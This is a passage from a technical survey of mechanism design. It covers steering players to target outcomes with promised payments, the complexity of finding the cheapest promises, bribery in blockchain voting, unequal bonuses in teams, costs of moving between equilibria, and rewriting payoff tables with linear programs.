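| **X** | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |

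The formula gives costs of 11, 9, 9 and 11 for the four acceptable outcomes when each is the only target. But a promise of 1 to the row player at (A, L) makes A dominate X, and a promise of 1 at (B, R) makes B dominate Y. The designer never pays more than 1. Each undesired action needs only one desired action that dominates it, and the designer can choose a different one for each. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which each of four outcomes costs 11 alone but the set of all four costs 2, and they show that the gap between the cost of a single outcome and the cost of the set can be arbitrarily large.

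Finding the cheapest promises for a set is much harder than applying the formula, but nobody proved this until 2016. Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed in 2003 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They translated logical formulas into two-player games and argued that promises costing at most 2 exist only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that such promises exist for unsatisfiable formulas too. The error shows up when the price formula is applied to outcomes in the target set at which both players choose the same variable. At these outcomes the first player gets 2 but could get 3 by deviating, and the second already gets the highest payoff available, so each outcome costs 1 whatever the logical formula is.

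Deng and colleagues gave the first correct proofs that the problem is NP-hard. One proof covers games with six players. The other covers games with two, but it counts an action as dominated if a mixture of actions dominates it, even when no single action does. *Game Implementation* later proved NP-hardness for two players with ordinary dominance, even when the designer has no money to spend.

That proof starts from a covering puzzle with 3n elements and 3n sets of three elements, where each element is in exactly three sets. The puzzle is to decide whether n of the sets cover every element exactly once. In the corresponding game, a player can name an element alone, which is undesired, or name it together with one of its three sets, which is desired. The first player gets 2 for naming an element alone whenever the second player names that element with any of its sets. If the first player names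 it with a set instead, the payoff is 2 only if the second player names the same pair.

To make the pair dominate the element alone, the designer must promise 2 for the cases in which the second player names the element with a different set. With a budget of zero, those cases must never occur, so the second player can be left with only one set for each element, the one chosen to cover it. Payoffs of 1 ensure that a set chosen for one of its elements is chosen for all three. The first player tries to match the second player's element while the second tries to stay one element ahead, which forces the cover to include every element. Promises that never have to be paid therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The hard part is deciding which desired action should dominate each undesired one, because the necessary payments are easy to work out from that choice.

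*Game Implementation* also extends the corollary about equilibria to sets of outcomes defined by the actions each player is allowed. The designer can steer players to such a set without paying at any outcome in it exactly when, for each action a player is not allowed, that player has an allowed action that does at least as well against every combination of the others' allowed actions. Checking a given set is quick, but it is difficult to find a smaller set that passes the test inside a large set of acceptable outcomes.

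Monderer and Tennenholtz had hoped that the problem would become easy if every target outcome had to remain possible. Their algorithm raises the promises evenly across the target set until the undesired actions are dominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which it spends 5 when 3 is enough. Their replacement algorithm tries every way of assigning undesired actions to desired ones, but it overlooks cases in which one desired action dominates another. *Game Implementation* corrects the replacement for a large class of games and proves that the problem is also NP-hard when every target outcome must remain possible.

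These results concern the worst case, so a designer may still be able to find suitable payments for a moderately sized game. Deng and colleagues limit the payment to each player rather than the total, which lets standard optimisation software solve the problem. In 500 random two-player games with ten actions each, their method's cost averaged less than 1% more than the cost found by exhaustive search. Their program took under four minutes for games with 70 actions per player, whereas exhaustive search took almost ten minutes for games with nine.

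### Private information and auctions

Enough money can buy any outcome when the payoffs are known, but not always when players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player may be one of two types, and the designer wants the first type to choose U and the second to choose D. Against one of the opponent's actions, the first type gets 0 from U and 7 from D, and the second gets 5 from U and 4 from D. The designer cannot tell the types apart, so both receive the same promises, x for U and y for D. The first type will choose U only if x exceeds y by at least 7, and the second will choose D only if y exceeds x by at least 1, so no budget is large enough to get both choices.

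Promises do work in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, an important family. Bidders report what every bundle of goods is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. In the basic version, each bidder pays the loss that their presence causes the others. Reporting the truth is a dominant strategy, but with m goods it requires each bidder to report 2^m values.

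In other equilibria, bidders report fewer values. With four goods a, b, c and d, for example, they can report values as if they cared only about the pairs ab and cd and the full set. Reporting this way is best for a bidder if the others do the same. An outsider can make it a dominant strategy by promising each bidder a large sum for keeping to these bundles when somebody else does not. If everyone complies, the outsider pays nothing.

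The outsider can check that a report uses only the agreed bundles, but not that the values are true. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that bidders have no reason to lie about the values if the auction is frugal, meaning that it never gives a bidder goods that add nothing to the reported value of their bundle. Without frugality, the promise can fail to prevent lying. In their counterexample, a bidder who lies receives goods a, b and c instead of just a and b, and gets 1.1 instead of 1.

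### Promises and random play

The two free outcomes of the service-provider game are unfair, since one user gets 6 and the other 4. In the mixed equilibrium, each user chooses the fast provider with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 3.6. That outcome is also free, by the same corollary, if the designer can see the users' probabilities, for instance because they submit programs the designer can read. But usually the designer sees only the users' actions.

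Monderer and Tennenholtz solve this by having the designer randomise. The designer draws an action for each player with the equilibrium probabilities and privately recommends it. The designer also promises to pay any player who follows the recommendation when somebody else does not, and this payment is larger than any payoff difference in the game. Following the recommendation is then a dominant strategy, and when everyone follows, the designer pays nothing.

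The method also works for any correlated equilibrium, which is a lottery over outcomes that recommends an action to each player, and each player wants to follow the recommendation if the others do. The designer can therefore toss a fair coin to decide who gets the fast provider. A user told to choose fast gets 6 by obeying and 2 by switching, and a user told to choose slow gets 4 by obeying and 3 by switching. Each user's expected payoff is 5, which is as fair as the mixed equilibrium and better for both.

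### What the designer must observe

The designer has to know which actions the players chose. Suppose the designer in the service-provider game can see that the two users collided, but not at which provider. Any payment p to the second user for a collision must then be the same at both providers. The second user prefers slow when the first chooses slow only if p is at least 4, and prefers slow when the first chooses fast only if p is at most 1, so no promise makes slow dominant.

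The outsider can still get the outcome by assuming more about the users. If the outsider promises the first user 2 for any collision, fast becomes dominant for that user, and a second user who foresees this will choose slow. Because the outsider cannot observe play well, it has to rely on the second user's confidence that the first will choose fast.

### Belief in the promise and the money behind it

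Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, count outcome-dependent payments among the commitments that others can verify after play. They expect reputation or court-enforced contracts to make such commitments credible. Reputation is less certain to support promises that need not be paid, because a designer whose promises succeed never pays and so builds no record of paying.

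Larger promises can make up for some doubt about payment. The smallest promises that steer the two users are 1 and 4, and they work only if the users are certain of being paid. If the users care about expected payoffs, promising each of them 10 works as long as the first thinks payment is at least 10% likely and the second at least 40%. But a larger promise takes more money to honour, which may make the users doubt it more.

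A bribery scheme for blockchain voting shows how much money may be needed to back a promise that never has to be paid. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The target is SchellingCoin, a system in which participants vote on whether a statement is true and the system pays P to everyone who votes with the majority. As *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explains, an attacker who wants a "true" verdict promises slightly more than P to those who vote "true", payable only if the majority votes "false". Voting "true" is then better whatever the others do, so everyone votes "true" and the attacker pays nothing. The corollary applies here because a unanimous vote for "true" was already an equilibrium.

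Buterin (2015) observes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that the attack depends on an attacker who is willing to commit to a large enough bribe. With 1,001 voters and P equal to 1, up to 500 people could vote "true" and still lose, so the attacker must be able to pay slightly more than 500. Locking the money in a smart contract would remove doubt about payment, but would tie the money up until the vote is over. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues show in *Mechanism Design by Creditability* that even a "bankrupt" designer can quickly work out whether an outcome costs nothing. But players who knew about the bankruptcy would have no reason to believe the promises.

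A second promiser can also spoil the scheme. If a rival offers slightly more than P to those who vote "false" when the majority votes "true", every voter wants to be in the minority. A unanimous vote is then no longer an equilibrium, and after any other vote one of the two promisers has to pay the losing side. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave the case of several interested parties open.

### Players who collude

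The theory assumes that players do not make deals with each other, and Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that colluding players might exploit the promises. Their own example is vulnerable to this. With promises of 10, the users get 6 and 4 at the target, a total of 10. If both choose the fast provider instead, the first gets 13 and the second 3, a total of 16. The first user can offer the second 4 to switch to the fast provider, which leaves them with 9 and 7, so each gains 3. The designer, who expected to pay nothing, loses 10. Sharing the slow provider would also give the users a higher total than the target, 14.

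The users need a binding agreement to do this. Once the first user has chosen fast, the second still gets 4 from slow and only 3 from fast, so the second will switch only if sure of being paid. This may be a serious obstacle for strangers on a network, but two firms with a lawyer could easily overcome it.

Smaller promises remove the temptation to collude. Without promises, the users get 6 in total if they share the fast provider and 4 if they share the slow one, compared with 10 at the target. They therefore gain nothing by colluding if the first promise is at most 4 and the second at most 6. Promises between 1 and 4 for the first user, and between 4 and 6 for the second, steer the users and are safe from collusion. But these promises require more trust. Even at the upper limits, the first user must think payment at least 25% likely, and the second at least two-thirds likely. Promises of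 10 are sensible only if distrust is a greater danger than collusion.

### Promises by the players themselves

Anderson, Shoham and Altman studied the case in which one of the players, rather than an outsider, promises the others money for particular outcomes. In the service-provider game, the first user can promise to pay the second 4 if both choose the slow provider. This makes slow the dominant choice for the second user, so the first chooses fast and gets 6 without paying anything. But the second user could make the same promise to the first and take the fast provider instead. If both make the promise, the payments cancel out and leave the original game unchanged, so each user wants to be the only one to make it.

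*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies games in which an informed player advises another who makes the decision. Either or both can promise payments that depend on the facts and the action taken, and the paper compares different orders of commitment. It contrasts these promises, which players choose for their own benefit, with k-implementation, in which an outside designer looks for the cheapest way to reach a given target.

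## Team effort and coordination: removing the bad equilibrium

A designer who can observe everybody's actions can remove a bad equilibrium at no cost by promising payments that never have to be made. An employer often can't see who worked hard, only whether the project succeeded. If a bonus is large enough to get somebody to work when nobody else does, the employer then also has to pay it when everybody works. Making universal effort the only equilibrium therefore costs more than making it one of several.

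### Winter's team model

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2003) studies n identical workers who decide at the same time whether to work or shirk. Working costs each worker c. If k of them work, the project succeeds with probability p(k), and each worker receives a bonus agreed in advance. If it fails, nobody gets anything. The main case has increasing returns, meaning that each additional person who works raises the probability of success by more than the previous one did.

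Winter (2024) sets out the standard example in lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*. Each worker has one task, which always succeeds if the worker works and succeeds with probability α otherwise. The project needs every task to succeed, so if k of the n workers work, it succeeds with probability p(k) = αⁿ⁻ᵏ. With two workers and α = 1/2, this probability is 1/4 if nobody works, 1/2 if one does and 1 if both do.

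A worker who expects k others to work raises the probability of success from p(k) to p(k + 1) by joining them. This is worth the effort if the bonus is at least

b(k) = c / [p(k + 1) − p(k)].

Under increasing returns, b(k) falls as k rises. With an effort cost of 1, a worker in the two-person team needs a bonus of 4 to work alone but only 2 to work alongside the other.

If universal effort need only be an equilibrium, the employer can offer 2 to each worker. (As before, these figures are limits, and a small margin breaks the ties.) The workers' expected payoffs are then:

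| | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **First works** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **First shirks** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shirking together is also an equilibrium, and a strict one, since a worker who starts working alone drops from 0.5 to 0. The employer can remove it by raising the first worker's bonus to 4:

| | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **First works** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **First shirks** | 2, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

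With a small margin added, the first worker works whatever the second does. The second can foresee this and works too. The bonuses now total 6 instead of 4, so making the equilibrium unique takes an extra 2 in bonuses.

The same method works for any number of workers. The employer puts them in some order and pays the first b(0), the second b(1), and so on up to b(n − 1) for the last. Working is dominant for the first worker, and for each later worker given that all the earlier ones work.

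No cheaper bonuses will do. The outcome in which nobody works must not be an equilibrium, so some worker must gain by working alone, which takes a bonus above b(0). If only this worker works, they have no wish to stop, so somebody else must gain by joining in, which takes a bonus above b(1). Both workers now have bonuses above b(1), so neither wants to stop, and a third must gain by joining, which takes a bonus above b(2). The argument continues until everybody works, so the bonuses must add up to at least b(0) + b(1) + … + b(n − 1).

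This sum can grow quickly. With α = 1/2 and an effort cost of 1, three workers need bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, a total of 14, where 6 would be enough to make universal effort an equilibrium. Ten workers need 2,046 instead of 20. The first gets 1,024, because one person working alone raises the probability of success by only 1/1,024. Few projects would justify such bonuses, so an employer with a large team has good reason to look for another way to remove the bad equilibrium.

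### Why equal workers get unequal pay

The two workers in the example do equally demanding work and contribute equally to success. Their bonuses differ because the first has to be willing to work even if the second shirks, while the second can rely on the first to work.

The employer could also remove the bad equilibrium with equal bonuses, but each would have to be 4, for a total of 8. At least one worker must be willing to start alone, and once one is, the extra 2 for the other is unnecessary.

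With diminishing returns the problem disappears. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither worker works, 3/4 if one does and 1 if both do. A worker then needs a bonus of 2 to work alone and 4 to work alongside the other. The employer must offer each worker 4 to make universal effort an equilibrium, and this already makes working dominant for both. Winter proves that every least-cost scheme gives each worker a different bonus if and only if there are increasing returns.

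If the workers are identical, the employer can choose their order at random. Tiny differences between workers determine the order and can have large effects on pay. Winter's slides give an example with three workers whose effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The only optimal bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the worker with the lowest cost. Someone must receive the largest multiple of their effort cost, and the employer pays least when that person has the lowest cost. Similarly, if the workers differ slightly in how much their effort matters, the one whose effort matters most gets about twice as much as the next.

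Real workers may resent unequal pay and work less as a result, but the model doesn't include this effect. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested unequal pay in the laboratory by varying both the rewards and the production technology. Unequal rewards could raise effort by making it easier for teams to coordinate, but the effect depended strongly on the technology. Equal treatment was neither necessary nor sufficient for high performance. These results fit Winter's theory, in which unequal pay is useful only for some technologies, and suggest that resentment doesn't always cancel out the benefit.

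### Divide-and-conquer offers

Paying one person enough to act alone and relying on that person to bring in the others is called divide and conquer. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies it in a broader setting, where a principal trades with several agents and each trade affects the other agents. Unlike Winter's employer, the principal can see what each agent does, but each agent's contract can depend only on that agent's own action.

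Consider a platform with two potential users, A and B. Joining alone is worth nothing to either. A would pay up to 10 to join if B also joins, and B would pay up to 4 if A also joins. If the platform could count on both to join, it could charge them 14 in total, but at those prices it would also be an equilibrium for neither to join. Divide and conquer removes that equilibrium by letting B in for free with a tiny subsidy and charging A just under 10. The subsidy makes B strictly prefer to join whatever A does, so A can count on B and joins too. Charging B instead of A would bring in only about 4, so the most the platform can earn this way is about 10, which is 4 less than if it could count on both to join.

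Chan (2025) points out in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that the principal could usually avoid this loss if contracts could depend on what the other agents do. For example, the platform could promise each user a refund if the other stays away. The extra cost of ensuring a unique equilibrium in both Winter's and Segal's models therefore comes from limits on what a contract can depend on.

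Segal proves that a principal who insists on a unique equilibrium must use some form of divide and conquer, and Chan finds the best order of agents for a large class of games. In a network, the principal should start with the agents who have the lowest ratio of valuation to importance, where valuation is how much they care about their contacts' participation and importance is how much their own participation matters to their contacts. The number of contacts doesn't affect the order, because a well-connected agent benefits more agents but also receives benefits from more, and these two effects cancel out.

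Halac (2025), in *Contracting for Coordination*, describes the aim of this literature as the best payoff a principal can guarantee across all equilibria. Chan shows that the offers that are best for a principal who insists on a unique equilibrium are often also best for a less pessimistic one. In the platform example, if the users always settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one when neither user is sure of the other, the platform still can't get more than 10. This is because joining is risk-dominant only if A's price divided by 10 plus B's price divided by 4 is at most 1. If the platform expects the users to choose the better equilibrium more readily than risk dominance predicts, it may do better to charge more.

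Segal also studies two bans, one on offering different contracts to different agents and one on steering agents to the principal's preferred equilibrium. If agents are more eager to trade when others trade more, as on the platform, either ban reduces total trade. If they are less eager, the bans have little or no effect on it. Both bans typically make the outcome more efficient, so a rule against unequal offers need not harm the agents as a group.

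### Keeping workers uncertain about their rank

In Winter's model, the employer announces all the bonuses publicly. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that the employer can pay less by telling each worker only their own bonus.

In the two-worker example, suppose that the first worker gets a bonus of 4 or 2 with equal probability, and the second knows these odds but not the result. The second worker knows that the first will work if offered 4. Even if the first works only then, the second's effort raises the probability of success by 1/2 half the time and by 1/4 otherwise, or 3/8 on average, so the second needs a bonus of 1/(3/8) = 8/3. With that bonus, the second works, so the first also works when offered 2. The expected total bonus is 3 + 8/3, or about 5.67, compared with 6 when bonuses are public.

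The employer can save more by making both workers uncertain. It secretly picks one of them as leader and the other as follower, and draws a number from 1 to m. The leader's rank is this number, and the follower's rank is one higher. Each worker learns only their own rank. A worker with rank 1 must be the leader and gets 4, and a worker with rank m + 1 must be the follower and gets 2. A worker with any rank in between thinks the two roles equally likely and gets 8/3.

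Working is dominant for a worker with rank 1. A worker with rank 2 knows that the other is equally likely to have rank 1 or 3, so they are willing to work for 8/3 even if a worker with rank 3 would shirk. The same reasoning then applies to rank 3, and so on. The expected total is 16/3 + 2/(3m), which is 6 for m = 1, about 5.56 for m = 3 and 5.4 for m = 10. In the limit as m goes to infinity, both workers get 8/3 and the price of uniqueness falls from 2 to 4/3.

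Secrecy saves money because the first increase in a worker's confidence that the other will work reduces the required bonus the most. Raising that confidence from zero to one half reduces the bonus from 4 to 2.67, while raising it from one half to certainty reduces it only to 2. The employer therefore does best to give both workers some confidence, and equal workers get equal pay. Small differences between workers also no longer cause large differences in pay.

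Halac and colleagues conclude that pay transparency rules may be a poor remedy for discrimination, since in their model the employer treats equal workers unequally only when contracts have to be public. They also find that secrecy loses its advantage if workers can show each other their contracts, which may help explain why many American firms forbid employees to discuss pay. But under the secret scheme with m = 10, a worker with rank 11 must reason step by step through all ten lower ranks to be sure that the other will work. Public bonuses in a team of two need only one such step, so they look safer for an employer who doubts that the workers reason that far.

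### Changing how the team works

The employer may avoid paying extra for uniqueness without secrecy. If the workers can make agreements with each other, bonuses of 2 each are enough. Both would rather work together for a payoff of 1 than shirk together for 0.5, so they would agree to work. Winter proves that when workers can make such agreements, equal bonuses of b(n − 1) are optimal for any technology with increasing returns.

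Letting one worker see what the other has done is cheaper still. Suppose the second worker has a bonus of 2 and observes the first before deciding. The second will work if the first has worked and shirk otherwise. If the first worker shirks, the probability of success therefore falls from 1 to 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the first worker needs a bonus of only 1/(3/4) = 4/3. The total is about 3.33, which is less than the 4 needed to make it an equilibrium for both to work when they decide at the same time. A single person doing both tasks would need only 2.67, because shirking on both would reduce the probability of success to 1/4.

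The employer can also have the workers send messages first. In Yuan's mechanism, from *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, each worker publicly chooses "collaborate" or "monopolize", and these messages determine the bonuses. The employer then pays nothing extra for strategic uncertainty, so the total in the two-worker example would be 4. However, the mechanism relies on workers repeatedly ruling out weakly dominated strategies, which is a stronger assumption than the one behind Winter's bonuses.

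The employer may also be able to divide the work differently. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the example of two consultants who have to produce an analysis and a report. If each does one task, a consultant who works alone achieves nothing, so no success bonus, however large, can rule out the equilibrium in which both shirk. If each does half of each task, a consultant who works alone gives the project a 50% chance of success. With an effort cost of 1, a bonus of 2 each then makes working dominant for both.

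Hatakeyama proves that an employer who can freely choose the technology will pick one in which every worker adds the same amount to the probability of success, and will pay them all the same. With three workers and an effort cost of 10, the bonuses total 90, compared with 180 for one technology with increasing returns. Part of this saving comes from choosing a project that always fails if nobody works. In the two-worker example, if the probability of success with nobody working stayed at 1/4 and each worker added 3/8, the bonuses would be 8/3, the same as under secrecy. Lowering that initial probability to zero reduces the bonuses to 2.

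### Moving a group from one equilibrium to another

Winter's employer sets the bonuses before anyone acts. If a group is already in a bad equilibrium, a designer can instead pay people to move out of it step by step. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for the cheapest way to do this. One of its examples is the move from petrol to electric cars, which governments encourage by subsidising both cars and chargers.

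The model has one row player and k column players. The row player plays a two-player game with each column player, but must choose the same action in all k games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. In each round, players respond to what the others did in the previous round. To get a player to do something other than their best response, the designer must pay them the difference between the payoffs of the two actions. The total cost is the sum of these payments until all players reach the target equilibrium.

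A coordination game from Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, shows why the order of moves matters:

| | Column: old | Column: new |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: old** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: new** | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose the row player faces seven column players and everybody uses the old action. Moving everyone at once makes the row player lose 2 in each of the seven games and each column player lose 2, for a total loss of 28.

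The designer can instead begin by paying two column players 2 each to switch. The row player then gets 15 from either action, so will switch for at most a very small payment. While the row player switches, the designer must pay the two column players another 2 each to stay with the new action, because they are still responding to the row player's old one. In the third round, the other five column players see that the row player has switched and follow without payment. The whole transition costs 8, apart from any small payment to the row player.

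These payments are actually paid, whereas an outsider's promises could make the new equilibrium unique for free. Promises about what would happen if the others stuck to the old action do not help here, because the players look only at the previous round and don't anticipate each other's moves. The model is therefore better suited to people who react to current conditions than to people who plan ahead.

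Finding the cheapest path is hard in general. Huang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a free path exists is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed path is easy to check. Their proof uses much the same covering puzzle as the proof about promises, but here s sets of three must cover each of 3s elements exactly once.

The corresponding game has s column players, who all begin at a starting action and must reach a finishing action. On the way, each can name a set without losing anything. No column player will finish for free until the row player has finished, and the row player won't finish for free while any column player is still at the start. So at some point all s column players must be naming sets.

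At that point the row player gets 1 from finishing. Naming an element instead gives it 1 for each column player whose set contains that element. Finishing is therefore a best response only if no element is in two of the named sets. Since s non-overlapping sets of three contain 3s elements, they cover every element exactly once. So a free path exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This also rules out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed percentage of the minimum, unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems. When the minimum is zero, such an algorithm would have to find a free path, which would solve the puzzle.

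An algorithm can still guarantee a cost within a certain amount of the minimum. Huang and colleagues build a network in which the length of each link is the cost of one stage of the transition. Calculating a length exactly requires solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers, because players cannot be split between actions. The algorithm instead approximates the lengths, then uses a standard method to find the shortest route from the initial equilibrium to the target. The error grows in proportion to the row player's number of actions and the largest payoff, but not with the number of column players. It may therefore be small compared with the cost of moving a large group, though it could exceed the whole cost of moving a small one.

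Exact solutions are feasible when the number of column players or the number of actions each has is fixed and small. They are also feasible when payoffs are single-peaked, meaning they rise up to a best action and fall beyond it. Limiting the row player to two actions does not make the problem easy.

### Removing actions or changing attitudes to risk

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues doubt that payments are the right way to move players out of a bad equilibrium. They assume that players stay at the old equilibrium as long as it remains an equilibrium. In the table above, a subsidy of 1 for the new action would then change nothing, because a player who switched alone would get only 2 instead of 3, even with the subsidy. They recommend deleting the old action or replacing it with a new one, as a government might do by banning an obsolete technical standard or mandating a successor.

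Deletion works in this game, and it is enough to forbid the old action to the row player, since the column player will then choose the new one. A large enough change in payoffs also works. If the row player is fined slightly more than 2 for the old action, the new action becomes dominant, the column player follows, and nobody pays the fine. The argument therefore applies only to payoff changes that are too small. An advantage of a ban is that the designer needn't know how large the fine must be, though in practice a ban usually needs penalties to enforce it. Replacement gives the players something new to coordinate on, but its success depends on the payoffs of the new action, and the theorem simply assumes that the new game has a unique and efficient equilibrium.

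Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, change players' attitudes to risk rather than their available actions or payoffs. They have in mind artificial agents, whose attitudes a developer can train. In their example, action A yields 4 against A and 0 against B, while action B yields 3 against A and 2 against B. Everyone does best if all choose A, but B is safer. A risk-neutral player chooses A only if more than two-thirds of the others do.

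Players in this model meet random opponents and revise their actions one at a time, usually choosing the best response and occasionally making a mistake. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in the state that takes the most mistakes to leave. The designer can make some players more risk-seeking, so that they choose A even when few others do. Mohammadi and colleagues find that the designer has to change enough players and change each of them enough, and that doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of the other.

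In the example, if the designer changes everybody, A wins in the long run only if players prefer an even chance of 4 or 0 to an even chance of 3 or 2, and a slight taste for risk isn't enough for that. Suppose instead that the designer makes a share q of a large population so risk-seeking that they almost always choose A, and leaves the rest risk-neutral. When everybody plays A, the risk-neutral players will abandon it if a third of the population plays B by mistake. They will return to A if 2/3 − q of the population plays A by mistake. Returning therefore takes fewer mistakes than leaving only if q is more than one third, however risk-seeking the changed players are.

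Changing too few players can do harm. If 30% are strongly risk-seeking and the rest are risk-averse, the population can get stuck with each group playing a different action. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would get if they all played B.

A change in risk attitude is equivalent to a change in payoffs. In Mohammadi and colleagues' formula, a risk-seeking player with parameter β ranks actions by the expected value of exp(βz), where z is the payoff. With β = ln 2, or about 0.69, payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 count as 16, 1, 8 and 4. A risk-neutral player with payoffs of 16, 1, 8 and 4 would make the same choices, and would choose A if more than 3/11 of the others did. A developer who can retrain an agent may find this cheaper than paying it, but either method has to make up the same shortfall of A against B.

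## Rewriting a payoff table for one chosen pair of actions

The most direct way to steer two players is to rewrite their payoff table. The designer chooses one action for each player and looks for the nearest table in which that pair is the equilibrium. The distance between tables is usually the L1 norm of the change to both players' payoffs. The designer can lower payoffs as well as raise them, unlike an outsider who promises rewards and can only raise them.

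Eshoa and Zomorrodi (2024), in *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs*, turn this search into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. One of their examples is a population of microbes that need a nutrient that takes a lot of resources to make. Each microbe does better by letting the others make it, so the population collapses.

### Making the target an equilibrium

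Linear programs cannot handle absolute values directly, so Eshoa and Zomorrodi give every payoff two change variables, α⁺ for an increase and α⁻ for a decrease. Neither can be negative. If the old payoff is a, the new one is

b = a + α⁺ − α⁻,

and the program minimises the sum of all the change variables. Raising and lowering the same payoff would be wasteful, so at the minimum this sum equals the L1 norm of the change.

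Suppose the target is in row r and column c, and write b¹ and b² for the new payoffs of the row and column players. The target is a strict equilibrium with margin ε if

b¹(r, c) ≥ b¹(i, c) + ε for every other row i, and

b²(r, c) ≥ b²(r, j) + ε for every other column j.

A designer who only wants to make the target an equilibrium can calculate the smallest change by hand. Raising a player's payoff at the target helps against every alternative action at once, so the smallest change is always to raise that payoff until it beats the player's best deviation by the required margin. The total change is the sum of each player's largest gain from deviating, plus the margins. Monderer and Tennenholtz get the same number for a single target, but theirs is the money an outsider pays to make the target dominant.

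*Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the limit that payoffs must stay between −B and B. Any combination of pure strategies can still be made an equilibrium in which a player who deviates loses more than ε, as long as ε is less than 2B, because the designer can give each player B for the target action and −B for any other. A linear program finds the suitable table with the smallest change to the payoffs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It can instead maximise the players' total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player.

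One of the cost measures that McMahan and colleagues consider weights each change by how often the players reach the outcome it affects. In a game played once, only the change at the target then counts. The designer can reduce this cost to zero by lowering only the payoffs for deviating, as long as the limit −B leaves enough room. Fines had the same advantage over rewards when the designer cared about realised payments.

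### Removing the old equilibrium

In McMahan and colleagues' work, the designer announces the target, and the players can check that it is a strict equilibrium before following the advice. A designer who cannot count on the players to follow the advice must also remove any other equilibria they might settle on. In Eshoa and Zomorrodi's method, the designer lists the unwanted cells, and the program ensures that at least one player in each would gain by switching actions.

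The problem is harder because at least one player must have a better action in each unwanted cell. Either the row player must have a better row or the column player must have a better column, and a linear program cannot express this choice. Eshoa and Zomorrodi therefore add variables that can only be 0 or 1, one for each action to which a player might switch from the unwanted cell. Setting a variable to 1 forces that action to be the player's best reply there and to beat the unwanted action by at least ε. Setting it to 0 adds a very large constant to the inequality, which then has no effect. At least one variable for each unwanted cell must be 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which can be slow to solve in the worst case, but good commercial software exists for solving such programs.

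The examples also forbid changing the payoffs in the unwanted cells, because making the alternatives attractive is expected to be easier in practice. After finding one solution, the program looks for another that leaves out at least one of the changes just made. Each such requirement narrows the choice, so later solutions change the payoffs at least as much as the first.

| Game | Old equilibrium | Target | Changes in the first solution | Total | Solutions found |
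|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 3.03 | 8 |
| Snowdrift | One cooperates, one defects | Both cooperate | 2.01, 2.01 | 4.02 | 1 |
| Two players, five actions each | (S3, S3) | (S5, S2) | 7.01, 7.01, 3.01 | 17.03 | 38 |
| Four players, two actions each | All defect | All cooperate | 5.02, 1.02, 2.02, 0.02 | 8.08 | 32 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −4. The first solution lowers the payoff for defecting alone from 0 to −1.01 for each player, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It then raises the second player's payoff for cooperating alone from −4 to −2.99, so that this player would switch to cooperating if both were defecting.

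The eight solutions come from three independent choices. For each player, the designer can either raise the payoff for mutual cooperation or lower the payoff for defecting alone. The designer can also choose which player will leave mutual defection. Every combination changes the payoffs by a total of 3.03, but the designer may care which one the program returns. The first solution leaves the payoffs for mutual cooperation unchanged, so a designer who uses fines and rewards would pay nothing if both players cooperate. The second raises both of those payoffs, so the designer would pay 2.02 each time they cooperate.

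The Snowdrift game has two equilibria, in each of which one player cooperates and the other defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. Raising both payoffs for mutual cooperation to 5.01 makes cooperation dominant for both players, because each already preferred to cooperate against a defector. The program finds only this solution because the payoffs of 5 are in the unwanted cells and cannot be lowered. If they could be, four solutions would require equally small changes.

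In the game with five actions per player, the first two changes make (S5, S2) an equilibrium, and the third makes the row player prefer S5 to S3 when the column player chooses S3. In the four-player game, three changes make universal cooperation an equilibrium. The fourth, of only 0.02, breaks the fourth player's tie between cooperating and defecting when everybody else defects. The solution leaves the second player's payoffs unchanged, so this player must already have preferred to cooperate when everybody else did, although Eshoa and Zomorrodi describe defection as dominant for all four players.

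Eshoa and Zomorrodi also tested the method on random two-player games with between 20 and 1,000 actions per player. The largest had a million cells and two million payoffs. The median computing time grew almost in proportion to the number of cells. It helps explain this speed that each game had one target and one unwanted equilibrium, so the constraints involved only the rows and columns of those two cells, and all the other payoffs stayed as they were. They warn that the time may grow faster if the designer lists many cells. They suggest uses in diplomacy, market regulation and conservation, but all their tests use invented payoffs, and finding out the real payoffs in these applications may well be harder than solving the program.

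### Equilibria that the method can miss

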